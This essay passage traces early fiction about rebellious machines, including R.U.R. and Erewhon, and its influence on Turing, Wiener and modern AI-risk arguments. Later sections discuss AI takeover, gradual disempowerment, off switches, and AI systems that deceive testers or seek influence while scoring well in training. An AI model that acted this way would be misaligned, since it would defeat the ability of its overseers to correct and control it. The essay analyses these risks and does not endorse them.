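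Other parts of the novels make them harder to read as sympathetic to the conquered. RogerBW complains that the Spanish-descended Mexicans are all lazy and superstitious, and the mountain tribes feed people to an idol. The refugees then build their perfect society in Hawaii, which in 1889 was an independent kingdom with its own people. Reade may have feared colonised peoples' revenge without thinking they were owed anything.

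### Fear of the machinery itself

A simpler explanation is that people feared machines because machines killed them. In the year to June 1889, nearly 2,000 American railway workers died in accidents and about 20,000 were injured. Scalding steam was one of the most common horrors of a wreck. Reade's engine kills the way real engines did, and it never mentions wages, complains of ill-treatment or demands its freedom.

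We can choose between the explanations by replacing the machine with a human rebel and seeing how much of the story still works. Ryner's story would barely change, since a servant whose master has taken her child could lead the same march on the palace and make nearly the same speech. Reade's would no longer work, because the fear depends on the arms that uproot telegraph poles, the drained water towers and the furnace. Melville's would work only in part. A slave could kill Bannadonna, and the epigraph would suit the slave perfectly, but he would not do it by punctually following orders.

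The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the Jeanne stands for workers, the remedy is to pay them properly and leave their families alone, not to fit better brakes. Reade's locomotive makes no demand that anyone could meet, so people can only avoid building such a machine or make sure they can stop it.

### When nobody explains the malice

Reade's story is a weaker warning than Ryner's, whose readers know what Durdonc did wrong. Nobody in *A Mexican Mystery* finds out what turned the engine against people, so a reader who wanted to build a safer locomotive would not know what to change. If the cause was an Aztec spirit, engineers working elsewhere have nothing to worry about.

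Yet much of Reade's warning would hold even if the engine had no malice. The inventor removed the stoker, the person best placed to let the fire go out, and gave the engine arms strong enough to uproot trees, so it could refuel wherever they grew. After that, nobody could easily stop it, whatever made it go wrong. The telegraph poles show that it could do real damage while working exactly as he intended. Keeping a stoker, or building an engine that runs only on fuel people bring to it, would guard against a fault as well as a demon.

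The malice is also misleading because it suggests that a machine has to hate people to be dangerous. Melville's bell-ringer hates nobody, but it still kills Bannadonna, just as Moxon's machine kills Moxon.

### *R.U.R.*

The Czech writer Karel Čapek combined these elements in *R.U.R.* (short for "Rossum's Universal Robots"), which he published in 1920 and which reached the stage a year later. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Taylor and Dorin explain that Čapek's robots are artificial people made from living material. They have no feelings and cannot reproduce, because their makers consider both abilities unnecessary in a worker. The factory makes huge numbers of them to replace human labour, and robots also do most of the work there, under a few human managers.

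Čapek traces the robots' will to rebel to an attempt to reduce damage and an act of kindness. Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, wants them to feel pain so that they will stop carelessly breaking their fingers in machinery. Later he also makes some of them more irritable at the request of Helena, the director's wife, who hopes that robots will not hate people if they are a little more like them. Her husband replies that nobody hates people as much as other people do.

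The managers do not agree that this was the cause. Busman, who runs the business side, points out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots among many millions. He blames the number of robots, since the world kept ordering them and the company kept supplying them, so sooner or later they were bound to be stronger than humanity. His explanation does not depend on knowing why the robots were angry. Governments had made things worse by arming the robots, at first against human workers who were smashing them to save their jobs. Čapek's robots fight human workers, so they cannot simply stand for the working class.

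By the time of the revolt, people have also stopped having children. The robots call on their fellows everywhere to kill humanity but spare the factories, railways and mines, and they surround the island where the company makes them. The managers have only the secret formula for the living material to bargain with. Without it, the robots can't be replaced as they wear out, and they will die out. When the managers go to fetch the formula, they find that Helena has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

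This became the standard plot for later stories of artificial workers, in which a company mass-produces them, they acquire feelings their makers did not want, and they rise everywhere at once. Later versions often drop what happens next. The victorious robots beg Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he cannot, because he is not a chemist. They have overthrown the people they served but still depend on knowledge only people had. The play's one hope is a pair of robots who have fallen in love, whom Alquist sends out into the world as a new Adam and Eve.

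## Did these writers anticipate later fears about AI?

An early text can anticipate a later idea in three ways. It can describe the same outcome, such as machines ruling people, describe the same mechanism by which that outcome comes about, or influence a later thinker who reads it. One does not guarantee another. A later thinker can borrow Butler's outcome but propose a new mechanism, and two writers can describe the same mechanism without having heard of each other. Influence is the easiest to check, because footnotes and reading lists show what later thinkers read. Most of this early fiction's influence on later thinking about AI comes from Butler.

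### Turing and *Erewhon*

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and founder of computer science, cited Butler in a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He asked his audience to suppose that people could build thinking machines. These machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

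In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) describes the talk as a BBC broadcast and collects the evidence that Turing knew Butler's work. Turing listed "The Book of the Machines" among the references of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* and wrote that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. In 1948 he met Nicholas Furbank, later one of his closest friends, whose book on Butler came out that year. Turing had clearly read the novel, but his mother's guess about its effect is weaker evidence, since she made it after his death and hedged it.

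Turing took from Butler the idea that machines would win, but he thought they would do so by thinking better than people, whereas Butler's professor thought they would win because people would go on improving them for thousands of years. Turing did use a form of selection in his 1950 paper, which proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped that an intelligent experimenter would get results faster than evolution. Butler's footnote about his tobacco pipe similarly called human selection "more prompt" than nature's. There is no evidence that Turing had seen that footnote, and anyone who compares a breeder with nature may notice the difference in speed.

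Gonçalves also compares Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, with a passage in Butler's *Unconscious Memory* (1880). Butler imagines a toy mouse so complicated that it seems to eat, drink and clean its face, and asks whether we would at first take it for a living thing. The two set-ups are alike, but Butler's observer is mistaken about the mouse, whereas Turing proposed that a machine that passed his test should count as intelligent.

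Turing's listeners, like Butler's readers, could not be sure how serious he was. Gonçalves thinks he was using satire to make a real point against intellectuals who valued their own cleverness too highly. The talk supports this reading, since Turing says intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, then assures them that they would have plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say". Trost had consoled Eliot's narrator in much the same way. Gonçalves is less convincing when he calls Butler's 1863 letter a satire of Darwin's theory, because Butler denied any such aim.

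In another broadcast, on 15 May 1951, Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years.

### Wiener and the off switch

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, treated Butler's idea as a prediction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complains that people dismissed it because they believed a machine could produce only what people had put into it. He answers with the example of a program that learned to play draughts and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He writes that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler of the dominance of the machine" comes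 nearer as machines improve.

Wiener gives two reasons of his own for the danger. The first is speed. People may be able to understand a machine in principle, but only long after it has acted. He compares these people to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because their limbs send them no information. Turing's plan of cutting the power has the same weakness, because an operator with a working off switch may not know in time that he should use it.

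The second reason is that a machine may pursue the wrong purpose. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice the country. Wiener concludes that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

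Wiener was a little unfair to Butler's period when he said its machines involved only power, without any thinking or communication. The steam engine's governor senses speed and acts on it, and Butler's argument relied on machines that regulated themselves. Wiener knew governors well, and he took the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the origin of "governor".

Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, so the three men's predictions of machine rule were not independent. Turing's and Wiener's own arguments about learning and speed carry more weight, because they drew those from computers and not from a novel.

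### Mumford, *Dune* and Dyson

Lewis Mumford, an American historian of technology, discussed Samuel Butler's 1863 letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). Joost Rekveld, an artist who reprints the letter online, reports that Mumford took everything in it seriously except the call to destroy all machines. Butler's description of men "bound down as slaves" to tend engines suited Mumford's own theme of the "megamachine", his word for a society that organises people like the parts of a machine.

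Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after the "Butlerian Jihad", a 93-year crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". The crusade produced a commandment against making a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". Readers disagree about where the name comes from. Sci Phi Journal takes it as an allusion to Samuel Butler. A blog post, *Rage against the machine* (2014), traces it to Herbert's friend Frank Butler, who had campaigned against a freeway in Seattle. The blogger reports finding almost no record of this campaign and dates the freeway's cancellation to 1970, so Herbert could have been honouring the protest but not its success. *Genetics and Eugenics in Frank Herbert's Dune-verse* accepts both references and considers the double meaning accidental. The long war that ends in a ban on machines resembles Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*,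 but this does not prove that Herbert drew on it.

Herbert's ban is also more selective. The Erewhonians judged machines by age and so banned a harmless mangle, whereas Herbert's characters forbid a particular kind of machine and keep their spaceships. Herbert also gives a different reason for the ban. Early in the novel, a character explains that people handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". Butler came close to this idea in 1865, when he described the rich as having more mechanical limbs than the poor.

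George Dyson, an American historian of technology, borrowed the title of Butler's letter for a book. Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines; or, the Origins of [Artificial] Life*, starts by asking, as Butler did, whether life is only very complicated mechanism. If it is, a machine could become complicated enough to be alive. Dyson looks for the beginnings of such life in experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli ran in 1953 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a computer with about five kilobytes of memory.

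Barricelli filled a row of 512 cells with numbers he chose by drawing playing cards. Simple rules moved and copied each number according to its neighbours, so that a number could reproduce only with the help of different numbers. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that copied themselves together and could repair damage. But parasites also appeared, and the simplest of them multiplied so fast that they overwhelmed the more complex groups and stopped evolution. Barricelli had to change the rules so that no parasite could reproduce more than once in a generation. A Butlerian city of machines would face the same problem if one of its diggers kept all the coal, but nobody could change the laws of nature to fix it.

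Dyson takes more hope than fear from Butler. According to the philosopher Suber's *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, Dyson argues that people and their machines are together forming a collective intelligence, much as neurons form a mind. Suber finds this idea intriguing but complains that Dyson supports it far less than he supports his history. The idea is closer to Butler's theory of machines as limbs than to his warning about machines as successors. Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998) notes that Dyson builds his story around Butler's quarrel with Darwin, which is another reason a machine takeover is not his main concern.

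### The rediscoveries of 2025

In January 2025 the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about Butler's letter, which Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had shared online. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* summarises the article. "Doom" is misleading, since the letter says people would probably be better off under the machines. The summary also wrongly says that the Erewhonians destroyed all machines from the previous 300 years. The professor asked for 300, but they settled on 271.

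The same year, David Gross posted Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" on an internet forum where people discuss AI risk. He had found most of her last book dull, but this chapter surprised him because it anticipated modern fears of AI so well.

Nobody seems to have traced any influence from Verne's boiler on later thinking about AI or nuclear weapons. This is unsurprising, because Kennedy's joke contains no argument that a later writer could develop. H. G. Wells's fiction, however, did influence nuclear physics. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year and later acknowledged the book's effect on him.

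### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The closest real counterpart to Kennedy's boiler is a calculation from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might ignite the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) examined this possibility in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb heated it enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei could fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction over the whole planet. But very hot air loses energy, chiefly because fast electrons give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it. The three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than it probably does, and the losses were still larger at every temperature.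 The margin was narrowest at more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the energy produced. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

A burning atmosphere would have the same outcome as Kennedy's boiler, in that a single device ends the world although nobody wants it to. The mechanism differs because the boiler must contain all the energy it releases, while a burning atmosphere would supply its own fuel. Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* comes closer, since in it one small reaction is supposed to spread through the Earth.

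Verne was also right about the danger that experts may get their sums wrong. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The force reached 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The error did not threaten the planet, but people had relied on the same kind of calculation to rule out a much worse disaster.

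The physicists knew which reactions could release energy and could calculate an upper limit on how fast those reactions would go. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, because there is no known formula that sets a limit on what a trained AI system will do.

### From useful machines to selfish ones

Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher, made an argument very like Butler's in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection works on anything, living or not, that varies, passes on its characteristics, and spreads more or less successfully because of them. AI systems meet these conditions because companies make many versions, build new ones from old ones, and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to favour systems that can replace people and work with less supervision. He also expects the most successful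 systems to deceive people and gain power when this helps them spread.

Butler anticipated the argument about competition, but he never explained how machines that people select for their usefulness would come to rule. Hendrycks offers two explanations. Buyers can choose only what seems useful, so a system that hides its faults may outsell one that reveals them. A company under pressure may also prefer a system that makes its own decisions, because waiting for human approval is slow.

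Hendrycks's argument therefore relies on the same mechanism as Butler's and strengthens its weakest step, but it is not conclusive. Breeders have produced very docile dogs, and AI companies can test for deception and discard systems that show it. They can also change a system directly, which no dog breeder could do. Whether selection favours honest systems or good liars depends on how well buyers and testers can tell them apart.

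### Who depends on whom?

Forster's people die because they cannot live without the Machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that institutions may stop depending on people. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. People would lose their influence bit by bit, even if no AI system rebelled or wanted power, and each loss would make the next harder to resist.

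The argument Kulveit and colleagues make is closer to Butler's comparison between people and horses than to Forster. In 1863 Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would need us. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that being needed protects people, but they draw the conclusion Butler avoided, that people lose this protection when they are no longer needed.

The premise is not entirely true. Rich countries look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners and the severely disabled, because laws and affection also protect people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections depend on institutions that AI would also change. A pension is safe only while voters or courts can make a government pay it. Their argument is strongest if all these institutions weaken together. If people kept firm control of even one, such as the state, they could use it to protect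 their place in the others.

Forster's warning about depending on machines also applies to AI, but it calls for different precautions. A hospital that could no longer work without its AI system would need a backup and staff who remembered how to manage without it. Those precautions would not help people whose government no longer needed them.

### Machines that work on their own design

Victorian machines helped to make other machines, but people controlled the drawings. In AI research, machines have begun to do part of the designing.

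OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has said it wants to automate AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers at OpenAI and its rivals already use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, to write code and run experiments.

These agents help to improve the design of their successors, which Butler's lathes could not do. They cannot yet reproduce without people, even in Butler's collective sense. Researchers still choose the tasks they hand over and decide what to do with the results. A new model also needs chip factories, power stations and mines, and people run most of these.

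In 2018, Taylor and Dorin wrote that they knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines. They had found the idea in fiction, beginning with S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), whose machines design their own offspring, and in stories by John W. Campbell and Philip K. Dick. Only seven years later, OpenAI set a date for an automated AI researcher.

### What the early writers did not imagine

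The most important idea missing from the early texts is that a machine may learn a goal its makers did not intend. Melville's bell-ringer has the purpose its builder gave it, Ryner's locomotive acquires a mother's feelings along with a mother's functions, and Reade never explains where his engine's malice comes from.

Developers train a modern AI system by having it try many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write a goal into it directly, and more than one goal can produce a high score. A system whose goal is to help people will often score well, but so will one whose goal is to please whoever does the scoring. The two may behave identically until the second finds a way to score well without helping anybody.

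Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, described this danger in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He argued that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and that such a system would perform well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence. Developers could therefore create one by accident, and its high scores would not reveal that it was seeking influence.

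Marshall came nearest to this idea in the 1860s, with his machine that learns from the results of its actions. If its keeper gave it coal whenever the workshop floor looked clean, it might learn to sweep or to push the rubbish behind the furnace, and it would get the same coal either way. Marshall could have noticed this from his own design, but he expected his machines to develop sympathy.

The idea began to take shape once people were designing and building learning machines. Turing warned in 1950 that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Wiener added that automatic programming hides the machine's real tactical intentions from its designer. But his bottle factory illustrates a simpler problem, because it does exactly what its owner asked. Christiano's concern would remain even if the owner had asked for the right thing.

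The early writers also missed how easily AI can multiply. Butler's machines had to mine metal and cast parts before they could reproduce, but a company with a spare computer can copy a trained system onto it in minutes. Butler expected the machines to overtake us "in the course of ages", and his professor thought in tens of thousands of years.

### Hits, misses and old fears

Anyone who searches enough old books for predictions of AI will find some, and Verne alone wrote more than fifty novels. Butler was right that people would build machines that could do more and more for themselves, but he also suggested that watches might drive clocks to extinction, and that passage is rarely cited as a prophecy. Mouton imagined the Earth dying of waste heat, and Barr imagined it burning because factories had taken nitrogen from the air. Readers who start with a modern fear and look for its ancestors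 will find the passages that match and overlook the rest. A fair test would list all the predictions first and then count how many came true.

Even a close match between an early story and a later fear may be weak evidence that the fear is justified. The match is evidence only if somebody was more likely to write the story if the danger is real than if it is not. Stories of servants who overthrow their masters are very old, and Victorian readers were surrounded by new machines, so somebody would probably have written about machines taking over in either case. If the chance of such a story was 90 per cent with a real danger and 85 per cent without one, a person who had put the danger at 50 per cent should raise that estimate to about 51.

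The fact that we are still in charge doesn't refute these early forecasts, although some people dismiss the fear of machines because it has been around since 1863. Butler spoke of ages, Eliot's narrator of "a thousand years or so" and Turing of a millennium, so none of them has been proved wrong yet, though forecasts without a date deserve little credit for that. Reade did set a date, since his engines had driven people out of the continental United States by 1950, but he was writing an adventure story.

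In the discussion of Gross's post, one reader raised a better objection. He argued that if a Victorian novelist could state the fear, it cannot depend on how modern AI works and more likely comes from a general distrust of artificial minds. Another replied that Leonardo da Vinci had believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, which did not make the Wright brothers' calculations irrelevant. The first reader answered that he meant people who think disaster is likely, not merely possible.

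Both readers were partly right. Butler's and Eliot's arguments can show at most that machines might replace people. Someone who thinks this probable, or expects it soon, needs evidence about the systems companies are building now, including whether training gives them the goals their makers intended. Butler's early description of the danger is not a reason to believe in it or to reject the modern evidence.

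### Did the nineteenth century know its risks?

Taylor and Dorin think people who discuss AI have neglected this history. They find that modern debates seldom cover anything before the first digital computers of the 1940s and 1950s, although writers were discussing self-reproducing, evolving machines by the 1860s. They concede that they searched mainly in English and that their selection may favour gloomy works.

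Their survey nevertheless includes many hopeful ideas that the rediscoveries of 2025 left out. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal expected people to replace parts of their bodies with machinery and settle in hollow globes in space that could build more globes. In Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live together peacefully until invaders from another solar system wipe out humanity. The last two people console themselves that the machines will go on. Butler's successors therefore argued about whether replacement would be a catastrophe as well as whether it would happen.

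Thomas Moynihan, the historian who distinguishes extinction from apocalypse, argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that human extinction is a modern idea. People first had to learn that species die out and accept that nothing guarantees intelligent life a place in the universe. Émile Torres argues instead in *Human Extinction* (2023) that some ancient Greek philosophers had already imagined humanity disappearing, but that Christianity made the idea almost unthinkable for centuries. In Torres's account, it became widely credible only in the 1850s, when physicists concluded from the laws of heat that the Earth must eventually become uninhabitable, and most people began to fear human self-destruction only after the invention of nuclear weapons.

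Torres's dates fit the stories better in one respect, because few writers of the time imagined people destroying the Earth on purpose, as Odoevsky and Cromie did. But a historian who looks only for extinction will miss Butler's main idea, that people could survive as domestic animals and lose control of the future without dying out.

In *L'Apocalypse joyeuse* (2012), published in English as *Happy Apocalypse*, the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that people in the nineteenth century knew the risks of progress and overrode them. He is challenging another belief, that they trusted in progress and did not see its dangers. Neighbours of chemical works complained of poisoned air and went to court. In 1810 the French government introduced a system of official permits for such factories, which made them much harder to close. In 1823 it set technical standards for high-pressure boilers.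 Fressoz thinks rules like these reduced the danger but also made it acceptable, because the law now protected any factory or boiler that met the standard.

The British evidence supports Fressoz on known, local harms. Mill managers put bricks on safety valves even though boiler explosions were in the newspapers, and alkali makers built taller chimneys when they could have captured their acid. But his account does not fit the fear that machines would succeed humans. Many of Butler's first readers thought he was making fun of Darwin, so they had no serious concern about machines to override.

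In this respect, AI now resembles the boilers more than it resembles Butler's letter. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have since built much more powerful systems. Their leaders could answer that rivals would have built them anyway. Butler's professor described that competitive pressure in 1872.
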